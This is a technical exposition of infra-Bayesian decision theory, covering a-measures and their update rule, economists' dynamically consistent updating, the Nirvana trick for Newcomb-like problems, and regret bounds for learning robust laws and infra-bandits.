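To stay consistent with its plan, the agent has to count what it would have earned if the coin had shown tails. It would have said "tails", so that branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The heads branch keeps its original weight of 1/2.

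| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the values of matching the coin and of always saying "tails" in the earlier table, so the agent again prefers "tails".

The weights matter more when the distributions disagree about how likely the observation was. Suppose distribution A gave it a probability of 0.5 and distribution B only 0.01. Conditioning each distribution separately discards this fiftyfold difference. The agent could instead keep the probabilities as scale factors, but scale factors alone make things worse. The expected reward under B is now multiplied by 0.01, so B nearly always gives the smaller number, and the agent chooses its action based on the distribution that predicted the observation badly.

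Suppose action X yields 0.4 under A and 0.1 under B, while action Y yields 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B. Suppose also that the agent would have expected 0.5 under either distribution if the observation had not occurred. The unseen branch is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under A and 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 under B.

| Worst case of | Separate conditioning | Scales only | Scales and unseen branch |
|---|---|---|---|
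| X | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.30 |

Only the last column agrees with the choice the agent would have made in advance.

Appel and Kosoy therefore replace each distribution with a pair (λμ, b), which they call an a-measure. Here μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is its scale, and b ≥ 0 is an offset that holds the value from branches that can no longer happen. Under an a-measure, a reward function f has the value λE_μ[f] + b. The "a" stands for affine, which means linear plus a constant.

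An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any of them gives:

E̲[f] = min over (λμ, b) in the set of λE_μ[f] + b.

The set must be closed and convex, like a credal set, and the lower expectation must vary continuously with f. It must also be normalised, which means that E̲[0] = 0 and E̲[1] = 1, so a reward certain to be 0 is worth 0 and a reward certain to be 1 is worth 1. Finally, the set must contain every point that could join it without lowering the minimum for any f between 0 and 1. This last condition removes duplicates, since any two different infradistributions then disagree about the value of some f. (The full definition also admits measures with negative parts if the offset is large enough to make up for them. These extra points never determine the minimum on their own, so calculations can leave them out.)

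A credal set is an infradistribution in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. Kosoy calls this a crisp infradistribution. One can also describe an infradistribution by its lower expectation E̲ alone. E̲ is linear in f for a single probability distribution but only has to be concave for an infradistribution, so the value of a mixture of two rewards is at least the same mixture of their values. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion has the same content.

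### The update rule

Let L be 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others, and let g be the reward that the agent's plan brings on those other histories. Write μ(f) for E_μ[f]. The raw update, in the notation of Aryal and colleagues, is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The measure λμL is the part of λμ on the observed branch, without rescaling. The term added to the offset is the expected reward from the branches the observation ruled out.

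After the raw update, the set is usually no longer normalised. To renormalise it, the agent subtracts E̲[0] from every offset, and divides all scales and offsets by E̲[1] − E̲[0]. In the coin example, the raw update gives E̲[0] = min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25 and E̲[1] = min(1, 0.75) = 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5.

| Scale and offset | Before | After the raw update | After renormalising |
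|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 |

Saying "heads" is now worth min(1 + 0.5, 0 + 0) = 0, and saying "tails" is worth min(0 + 0.5, 1 + 0) = 0.5. Before renormalising, these values were 0.25 and 0.5, so the order is the same.

The order never changes, whatever the example. Write E̲[f, g] for the original lower expectation of a reward that equals f on the observed branch and g elsewhere, and E̲′ for the lower expectation after the update. Then

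E̲[f, g] = E̲[0, g] + (E̲[1, g] − E̲[0, g]) E̲′[f].

The terms E̲[0, g] and E̲[1, g] don't depend on f. As long as their difference is positive, any f that ranks higher after the update also ranked higher before it. This property is called dynamic consistency. For "tails" in the coin example, the equation is 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5.

The difference E̲[1, g] − E̲[0, g] takes the place of the probability of L in Bayes' rule. It measures how much the agent's guarantee depends on what happens after L. If it is zero, the update is undefined, just as Bayes' rule is undefined for an event of probability zero. Appel and Kosoy also proved a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for weighted mixtures of hypotheses. The update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the difference computed for that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A hypothesis under which the guarantee is the same whatever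 happens after L therefore gets weight zero.

When the set has a single member (μ, 0), the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The raw update gives (μL, μ((1 − L)g)). E̲[0] is then the offset μ((1 − L)g), and E̲[1] is the offset plus μ(L), the probability of L. Renormalising subtracts the offset and divides μL by μ(L), which leaves μ conditioned on L. The result no longer depends on g, which is why a Bayesian can ignore the branches that did not happen.

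### Beliefs that depend on goals

With several members, g generally doesn't cancel, because the observation can leave them with different offsets and subtraction can't remove them all. The result of the update then depends on what the agent would have done elsewhere. Suppose the agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" on tails. The offsets are then 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" guarantees min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees min(0, 0.75) = 0. The agent should now say "heads", although the observation and the environments haven't changed.

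It also depends on the reward function. If the agent kept its original plan but COPY gave no reward on tails, the offsets would again be 0 and 0.25. So changing the rewards in a branch the agent knows did not happen would reverse its answer.

Two Bayesian agents with the same prior and evidence have the same posterior whatever their goals, so either could use the other's. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same law and evidence can end up with different infradistributions because their goals differ. To use what the other has learned, an agent then has to redo the update from the original law and the record of observations, using its own rewards.

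A commenter on the 2020 introduction asked why the earlier self's preference should prevail when the later self has seen the coin. Kosoy replied that one could also ask a Bayesian why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's, since priors are subjective. Consistency matters for learning algorithms because regret bounds are defined from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet one should keep to that standpoint. Kosoy allows for exceptions when the earlier self has reason to trust the later one more, for example because the later one has had time to compute more. The regret argument gives a designer who wants a guarantee from the start good reason to favor the earlier self, but it gives less reason to an agent that already knows the coin shows heads and cares only about what it can still get.

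### How economists dealt with the same conflict

Hanany and Klibanoff show the conflict with an Ellsberg urn that holds 120 balls, 40 black and 80 red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent's credal set lets the chance of red range from 1/4 to 5/12. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays 1. In one version, a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 1 whichever bet the agent planned.

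| Worst case | Planned, yellow pays 0 | Planned, yellow pays 1 | Separate conditioning on "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 1/3 | 7/12 | 4/9 |
| Bet on red | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/7 |

In advance, the agent prefers to bet on black if yellow pays 0 and on red if yellow pays 1. After conditioning each distribution separately, it prefers black in both versions, which breaks its plan for the version where yellow pays 1. Another well-known rule conditions only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. Here that leaves a 5/9 chance of red, so the agent bets on red in both versions and breaks its plan for the version where yellow pays 0. Once yellow is ruled out, the two versions are identical, so any rule that considers only what can still happen will choose the same bet in both and break one of the plans.

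The infra-Bayesian rule chooses correctly in both cases because the offset is different in each. When yellow pays 1, a distribution in which red has probability α has an offset of 2/3 − α, the probability of yellow. A bet on red is worth α + 2/3 − α = 2/3 under every distribution in the set. When yellow pays 0, the offsets are zero and black is better.

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) restricts the credal sets to get a rule that depends only on what can still happen. It calls a set rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the next observation with the conditional distributions of possibly different members after each observation always gives a distribution in the set. The paper proves that an agent that satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage, along with some standard conditions on preferences over time, is dynamically consistent exactly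 when its set is rectangular and it conditions each member separately. Such an agent can plan by working backwards from the last decision, which is very convenient in practice.

Any credal set can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but the larger set describes a different state of knowledge. For the coin, the additions include an environment that behaves like COPY on heads and like REVERSE HEADS on tails. Always saying "tails" then guarantees only 0.25, the same as matching the coin. The tie after heads is now consistent with the plan only because the plan guarantees less. In the urn, the chance of black was known to be 1/3, but in the enlarged set it ranges from about 0.26 to 0.43. If yellow pays 1, the worst case for betting on red falls from 2/3 to 4/7, below the 7/12 for betting on black. Epstein and Schneider found the same reversal in a similar urn and concluded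 that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

They argue that rectangular sets are natural in many economic models, for instance when an unknown mechanism chooses new probabilities at each step, as with the two levers in the previous section. Rectangular sets work less well for a coin with one fixed but unknown bias. The smallest rectangular set that contains the fixed-bias hypotheses also allows the bias to change after every flip, so an agent using it could never learn the bias.

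Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of distributions and give up the forward-looking rule. After an observation, their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, selected according to its plan and the options it had. In the urn, when yellow pays 0, it keeps distributions that now give black a probability of at least 1/2. When yellow pays 1, it keeps those that give black at most 1/2. A probability of exactly 1/2 satisfies both conditions, unless the agent can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 on either black or red. The probability of black must then be at least 19/36 when yellow pays 0 and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1.

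Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give algorithms for this kind of update in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* and describe them as easy to implement. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, a follow-up to the 2007 paper, Hanany and Klibanoff say the restriction to rectangular sets comes from the stronger form of consistency that Epstein and Schneider demanded. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the agent's chosen plan remain the best of the available plans that agree with it on the unseen branches.

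Appel and Kosoy's rule also preserves the agent's whole ranking of what it might do next, once its behaviour elsewhere is fixed. An ordinary credal set can't always express this ranking, even if the agent started with one, so the offsets are needed to describe its preferences after the update. After the renormalised update in the coin example, saying "tails" and receiving a sure 0.5 are equally good. If we halve both rewards, "tails" is still worth min(0 + 0.5, 0.5 + 0) = 0.5, but the sure reward is worth only 0.25. This violates certainty-independence, an axiom that every maximin agent with a credal set satisfies.

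Kosoy has since played down the rule's importance, and says that a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler already contained an equivalent rule, expressed through rankings of acts. Kosoy also doubted that the framework's guarantees ever depended on a good update rule, and considered good learning algorithms more important in practice. This fits the theory, because its guarantees are about policies, and an algorithm can follow a good policy without computing an infradistribution at every step. Kosoy even suspects that, where the agent can always get from any state to any other, an update that forgets everything except the current state would lose little. How general the sets need to be is also unsettled. Kosoy's later results on learning use a class narrower than credal sets, while some other applications seem to work better with offsets or scales.

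## Handling environments that predict the agent's choices

The environments described so far respond only to actions the agent has already taken. A predictor can respond to an action the agent has not taken yet, or to what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, so what happens depends on the agent's whole policy.

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor called Omega has already predicted the choice, and has put the million in box B only if it predicted one-boxing. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Box B is already full or empty, and taking box A as well adds $1,000 either way, so a causal agent takes both. Evidential decision theory evaluates an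 action by the expected reward conditional on taking it. One-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, so an evidential agent takes only box B.

If Omega never errs and the agent can't randomise, an ordinary environment can imitate Newcomb's problem by paying $1,000,000 for one action and $1,000 for the other, but no ordinary environment can imitate the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). In that problem, Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. When the coin lands heads, an agent that would have paid and an agent that would have refused have identical histories, yet only the first receives $10,000. An ordinary environment's response depends only on the history, so it can't produce both results.

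The setting is therefore non-realizable for a learner whose hypotheses are ordinary environments, however many it has. For each policy, some environment matches what an agent with that policy would experience, but no single environment does so for every policy. The agent could use hypotheses that refer to its own policy, but then it would need to know its policy to work out what a hypothesis predicts, and it would need those predictions to choose its policy.

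### What ordinary learners settle on

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied how standard learning algorithms behave when rewards depend on the agent's policy. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, and careful driving performs better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are timid, other drivers cut them off, so careful driving becomes slower and loses some of its safety benefit.

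The algorithms are value-based, meaning that they estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward available, given that the environment is responding to that policy. They proved that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to and that it eventually takes almost only the actions it rates highest. If the policy weren't ratifiable, the learner would eventually rate some other action higher and move away from the policy.

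In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full box B is worth 10 and box A is worth 5. Omega predicts one-boxing with the same probability p that the agent's policy gives it. One-boxing then has an expected reward of 10p and two-boxing has 10p + 5, so two-boxing looks better by 5 whatever p is. The average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. But the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, and it earns 5 instead of 10. (If the learner stops exploring, a weaker condition applies, which compares only the actions that the policy actually takes. Always one-boxing satisfies it.)

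Some learners never converge on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to the city where it predicts the agent will be, and the agent does best by choosing between two cities with equal probability. That policy is also the only ratifiable one, but a learner that takes its top-rated action except for occasional exploration never mixes equally, so it can't converge. However, some value-based learners do find the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, and hope to extend value-based methods to detect and correct such failures. They also mention learning the value of whole policies, which infra-Bayesian agents already compare.

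### The Nirvana trick

Appel and Kosoy found a way to describe a predictor using only ordinary environments. They call it the Nirvana trick, and for Newcomb's problem it works as follows:

1. List the policies Omega might predict. Here there are two, one-boxing and two-boxing.
2. For each one, write down an ordinary environment in which Omega has made that prediction and filled box B accordingly.
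3. Add a rule to each environment that if the agent ever acts contrary to the prediction, it enters "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward.
4. Put the environments into one set, without probabilities, and choose the policy with the best worst case.

| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
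| Two-box | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy chooses the worst environment for the agent, so he never chooses one that leads to Nirvana. This leaves each policy with only the environment where the prediction is correct, so the agent one-boxes. Without the Nirvana rule, one-boxing could leave the agent with nothing, while two-boxing would guarantee $1,000, so the maximin agent would two-box.

The trick relies on Murphy choosing an environment after the policy is fixed. Appel and Kosoy describe this as giving the policy an acausal channel to the environment, although each environment in the set responds only to actions. The agent never expects to reach Nirvana, because Appel and Kosoy require that for every policy, Murphy can choose at least one environment where the agent doesn't reach it. Otherwise the agent would neglect everything else to pursue an infinite reward that never comes.

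### Infinite reward, or the maximum forever

Nirvana can give infinite reward, or the maximum reward of 1 on every later turn. *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* (Appel and Kosoy, 2020) develops the infinite version because it covers more decision problems. Under that version, Murphy avoids any environment with even a tiny or remote chance of a contradiction.

An agent that chose between one-boxing and two-boxing by a coin flip would contradict either prediction half the time. Because contradicting a prediction earns infinite reward, the agent's expected reward would be infinite in both environments, so this version allows only deterministic policies. The update rule also needs a special step to keep infinite rewards on unobserved branches out of the offsets.

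A reward of 1 forever avoids most of these difficulties and fits better with learning theory, but it deters Murphy from mispredicting only if the agent is likely enough to contradict the prediction, and does so soon enough. Suppose a policy earns 0.9 a turn when Omega predicts it correctly. When Omega mispredicts it, the policy earns 0.1 a turn, but each turn there is a 1% chance that the agent contradicts the prediction and gets 1 a turn from then on. With a horizon of 100 turns, constant misprediction gives the agent an average of about 0.55, so Murphy prefers to mispredict. With a horizon of 1,000 turns, the average rises to about 0.92, so Murphy prefers to predict correctly.

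Both versions fail if the agent has no chance to contradict a wrong prediction. This happens in a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees the contents of box B before choosing. Omega fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Reward if Omega predicts correctly | Worst case with the Nirvana rule |
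|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $0 |

For the agent in the second row, Murphy can choose the environment in which Omega predicted that the agent would always two-box. Box B is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as Omega predicted. The agent would prove this prediction wrong by one-boxing if it saw a full box, but it never sees one. The maximin agent is therefore indifferent between the second and third rows, although the second is worth a thousand times as much.

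The infinite version works again if Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake, however rarely. To cover a perfect Omega, Appel and Kosoy extend it by letting an event have infinitesimal probability, meaning that the event is possible but its probability is smaller than every positive real number. Even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana is enough to keep Murphy from choosing an environment. One can also drop the environments and specify each policy's outcomes directly, since a law can assign any credal set to any policy.

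### Paying Omega after the coin lands tails

Before the toss, an agent that would pay in counterfactual mugging expects to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while one that would refuse expects nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. Nesov stipulates that the agent didn't know about the game beforehand, so it couldn't bind itself to pay, and that it will never meet Omega again. According to the wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents then refuse, though they would have seen the value of agreeing in advance.

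Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent follows the policy that looked best in advance. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a formal version. Without using any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. It then gives the output that this mapping assigns to the input it receives. The agent never re-evaluates the mapping after an observation, so it pays Omega.

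An infra-Bayesian agent updates but still pays. The Nirvana trick gives it one environment in which Omega predicted it would pay on tails and another in which Omega predicted it would refuse. The table shows the worst case for each choice, before the toss and after tails.

| Choice on tails | Before the toss | After tails, conditioning separately | After tails, counting the heads branch |
|---|---|---|---|
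| Pay | $4,950 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent conditioned each environment separately on tails, it would compare a loss of $100 with a loss of nothing and refuse. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the heads branch in the offset, which is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if Omega predicted payment and zero if it predicted refusal. Paying is then worth $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 in the environment where Omega predicted it, and Nirvana rules out the other environment. (The last column leaves out renormalisation.)

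Whether the advance plan should include paying depends on which predictors the agent might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better as long as p is below about 0.33. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of them it will meet, the worst-case expected value is zero under either policy, so maximin favors neither.

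Appel and Kosoy proved that, given a set of environments that depend on the agent's policy, an infra-Bayesian agent chooses exactly the policies with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. If the set has one member, this is the ordinary choice under updateless decision theory. The result holds for any such set in which changes to the policy in the distant future have little influence on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this condition allows an Omega that fills the box if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but excludes an Omega that demands one-boxing forever.

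### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

The Nirvana trick makes Murphy ignore every case in which Omega is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, the worst-case rule is a roundabout way of writing evidential decision theory, because an evidential agent could reach the same choice by giving those cases probability zero. But the two theories lead to different choices in counterfactual mugging, where the evidential agent updates on tails and refuses to pay.

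They also disagree about XOR blackmail. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, writes a letter demanding $1,000. The letter states that either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. The blackmailer sends it only if this is true.

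An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house is sound and refusing is evidence of termites. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when there are termites, and its expected loss is $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent compares these expected losses and refuses.

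| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The infra-Bayesian choices in the table match those of updateless decision theory, so a Bayesian who adopted that theory would do just as well on these problems. Infra-Bayesian theory differs in that it builds the policy-dependence out of ordinary environments and includes an update rule and a definition of learning. Still, Appel and Kosoy concede that their analysis of these puzzles is "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. They are much more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the problem by facing it repeatedly.

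Some philosophers reject this goal. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of a close relative of updateless decision theory, argues that two-boxing is rational in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem because it guarantees $1,000 more than one-boxing. This holds even though one-boxers usually end up richer. A designer who judges policies by the reward they bring can accept this argument and still prefer to build an agent that one-boxes.

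### Treating contradictions as missing probability

In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb (2025) handles predictors without adding a Nirvana reward. Gelb uses fuzzy sets, to which a distribution can belong to a degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary credal set either contains a distribution or doesn't. These fuzzy sets are made up of contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest number p for which the set contains the distribution multiplied by p.

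The missing probability is that of a logical contradiction, such as the agent acting against a perfect prediction. Gelb works with losses, and missing probability adds no loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, it therefore counts as a reward of 1, so a distribution scaled by p has the same value as an a-measure with scale p and offset 1 − p. Murphy still avoids contradictions for the same reason, but no quantity is infinite. In a later review of the 2020 introduction, one of its authors wrote that the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows naturally once the mathematics is elegant enough.

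Gelb's agent faces the same problem over many episodes. The model's state records the policy that Omega predicted and the observations so far in the episode. At the start of each episode, the prediction can be any policy. If the agent acts as predicted, the next observation follows the rules of the problem. If it doesn't, all the remaining probability on that branch disappears.

In XOR blackmail, let a loss of $1,000,000 be a reward of 0 and no loss a reward of 1. A policy of paying is worth 0.98901 when the blackmailer predicts it correctly. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts refusal, the letter comes only in the 1% of cases with termites, and paying then removes that 0.01 of probability. The remaining 0.99 has a reward of 1, so the total value is 1, and Murphy prefers the correct prediction. A policy of refusing is worth 0.99, slightly more than paying. Gelb shows that the model also leads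 to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and to paying in counterfactual mugging.

Infra-Bayesian decision theory still does not handle the transparent Newcomb's problem with a perfect Omega. Gelb traces the failure to the problem's violation of a condition called pseudocausality. A problem satisfies this condition if it has an optimal policy such that any other policy is also optimal when all of its possible histories are consistent with the first. In the transparent problem, an agent that always two-boxes only ever sees an empty box B and takes both boxes. This history is consistent with the optimal policy of one-boxing when box B is full and two-boxing when it is empty, but always two-boxing earns only $1,000 and so is not optimal.

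A perfect predictor doesn't always cause this failure. Suppose Omega instead leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box if it saw the box empty. The best policy is to one-box on empty and two-box on full, which earns $1,001,000, and Gelb's agent finds this policy. If Omega wrongly predicts two-boxing on empty, the agent faces an empty box and can contradict the prediction by one-boxing. In Appel and Kosoy's account, the framework can handle cases where the agent would make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising. It has difficulty when the agent would have to make a good situation worse to make it possible, because a false prediction then keeps the agent out of that situation.

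Noise also helps in Gelb's version, but only when the game is repeated. Suppose Omega fills box B with probability ε even when it predicts two-boxing on full. In a single episode, the policy of one-boxing on full and two-boxing on empty still has the same guarantee as always two-boxing. But if Murphy keeps the false prediction for n episodes, the probability that remains is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.37 after 100 episodes and 0.00004 after 1,000, so over a long run Murphy has to predict correctly in most episodes. One-boxing on full then has a higher guarantee than always two-boxing, and its guaranteed average approaches the true optimum.

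Gelb proves that this holds for every pseudocausal problem. As the agent becomes more patient, the best guaranteed value in the model approaches the best value in the actual problem, and policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the problem. A learner that has the model of Newcomb's problem among its hypotheses must therefore learn to one-box to have low regret, whereas the value-based learners of Bell and colleagues, if they keep exploring, can converge only to two-boxing. Aryal and colleagues have built a small simulated agent for problems of this kind. The 2020 framework also left out problems in which the agent forgets what it has done, such as the absent-minded driver, who can't tell which of two identical junctions he has reached. Its policies assign actions to complete histories, so they require perfect memory.

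## Learning which law holds, and how fast

An agent that has the right law can choose its policy by maximin, but a learner has only a class of laws and must find out from experience which of them it can rely on. Its regret, now called maximin regret, is its shortfall from the best reward that a law guarantees.

### What low regret guarantees

As before, V(π, Λ) is the worst-case value of policy π under law Λ. If σ is the policy with the highest worst-case value, then

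Reg(π, Λ) = V(σ, Λ) − V(π, Λ).

A class of laws is learnable in the same sense as a class of environments, with this regret in place of the old one.

Most results about the speed of learning use a fixed number of rounds T, without discounting, and laws that constrain each round separately. Such a law is an infra-bandit. It assigns a credal set Λ(a) to each action a, and in each round Murphy can pick any distribution in that set. Write v(a) for the lower expectation of the reward under Λ(a), and v* for the largest v(a). Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the regret over T rounds as

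Reg_T(π, Λ) = max over environments that Λ allows of (T v* − expected total reward of π).

These environments can change from round to round and react to the learner's past actions. So if Λ is true of the actual environment, the learner's expected total is at least T v* − Reg_T(π, Λ).

Several laws can be true at once, and the guarantee then holds for each. Suppose the learner has two levers and considers two laws about their average payments.

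| | Lever A | Lever B | Guaranteed over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 400, from A |
| Law 2 | anything | at least 0.65 | 650, from B |

If A really pays 0.4 and B pays 0.7, both laws are true. An agent with only law 1 pulls A forever and earns 400. A learner with low regret on both laws is guaranteed about 650, but it isn't guaranteed the 700 that B would bring unless the class also contains a true law under which B pays at least 0.7. The learner doesn't have to pick out one law as the true one, because low regret on every true law gives it about the highest guarantee among them. If no law in the class is true, the definition guarantees nothing directly.

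### Why the best average so far is enough

Any countable class of infra-bandits with finitely many actions is learnable. The usual method for ordinary bandits still works, which is to play the action with the best average reward so far and keep exploring, but less and less often. Matolcsi outlines the proof as follows.

1. Take any true law, and let a* be the action that guarantees v*. Each time the learner plays a*, its expected reward is at least v*, whatever has happened before. Murphy can choose when to be generous but can't go below this level.
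2. The learner never stops exploring, so it plays a* more and more often in total. By the law of large numbers, the average reward from a* eventually stays above v* − ε, for any small ε we like.
3. From then on, the leading action also has an average of at least v* − ε, or a* would replace it.
4. Now add up the rewards action by action. When an action led for the last time, its average was at least v* − ε, and afterwards the learner played it only to explore. Exploration and the early rounds make up a vanishing share of the total, so the overall average ends up at v* − ε or higher, apart from an error that tends to zero.

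Since ε can be as small as we like, the average regret tends to zero. The discounted reward is a weighted average of these running averages, so its regret also tends to zero.

Murphy knows the policy and can try to mislead the learner. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.4, and Murphy makes lever B yield 1 for the first 400 pulls and nothing after. The learner stays with B until B's average reward falls to 0.4, which takes another 600 pulls. By then the learner has earned 400 in 1,000 pulls, the same as A would have yielded.

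The policy doesn't refer to any law, so it learns all infra-bandits at once. The learner therefore gains nothing from having laws when there are only a few actions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that learning with finitely many actions reduces to a problem that the older algorithm Exp3 solves quickly. Laws become useful when there are too many actions to try one by one, or when actions have lasting effects.

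### Laws with states, and traps

Kosoy extended the result to laws with finitely many hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine a credal set for the next state, Murphy picks a distribution from it, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. According to Matolcsi, a class of these laws is learnable if every law in it is communicating. A law is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever Murphy does.

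A countable class of laws is learnable if every finite subset of it is. With the laws listed in order, the agent can use, for each horizon, a policy that does well on the first n laws, where n grows with the horizon slowly enough that the regret on those n laws still tends to zero. Every law is eventually among the first n, so the regret on every law tends to zero.

Traps must still be excluded. An ordinary environment is a law whose credal sets have one member each, so an infra-Bayesian learner also fails on the pair of environments from the first section, in which the first turn decides everything. The condition is also stricter than its classical version because it must hold whatever Murphy does. If a law allows a door to jam permanently and the agent has no other way back, the law isn't communicating, even if the actual door never jams.

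The argument about Bayes-optimal policies also applies to countable learnable classes of laws. The policy that minimizes weighted average regret is now the maximin policy for the weighted mixture of the laws. Finding it usually takes far too much computation, so the results below concern other algorithms.

### Why the benchmark is not the best action in hindsight

Researchers who study adversarial environments usually hold the learner to a stricter standard, the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose lever A always pays 0.4, while lever B pays nothing in the first half of the run and 1 in the second half. Always pulling B earns 0.5 a round. If the learner from the proof tests B in round t with probability 1/√t, only about 29% of its tests fall in the second half, so B's average never gets above about 0.29 and the learner stays with A. It earns nearly 0.1 a round less than the best lever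 in hindsight, however long the run. But if the law allows B to pay anything, the learner has almost no maximin regret, because the law guarantees only 0.4 a round.

Exp3 meets even the stricter standard when there are few actions. It estimates what each action would have earned by giving more weight to rewards from actions it rarely tries. Once actions have lasting effects, no algorithm can meet that standard efficiently in general. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem by Tian and colleagues that in some decision problems, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

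A combination lock illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each episode consists of 20 choices between two buttons, only one sequence opens the lock, and the learner can't tell how much of a wrong sequence was right. There are 1,048,576 sequences, so the learner may need hundreds of thousands of episodes to find the one that the best policy in hindsight uses every time. Under a law that allows the lock to stay shut whatever the learner presses, no policy can guarantee opening it, so failing to open it causes no maximin regret.

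The weaker benchmark makes learning possible in these cases, but it doesn't count rewards above the guarantee. A low maximin regret is therefore only as useful as the guarantees that the true laws in the class provide.

### Linear laws

Learnability alone doesn't determine how fast an agent learns. In many bandit problems, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows like √T. A learner needs about 1/ε² pulls to tell whether a lever pays 0.5 or 0.5 + ε, so in T rounds it can't reliably detect differences much smaller than 1/√T. Losing 1/√T in every round adds up to a regret of √T. After a million rounds, a regret of √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per round, while a regret of T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

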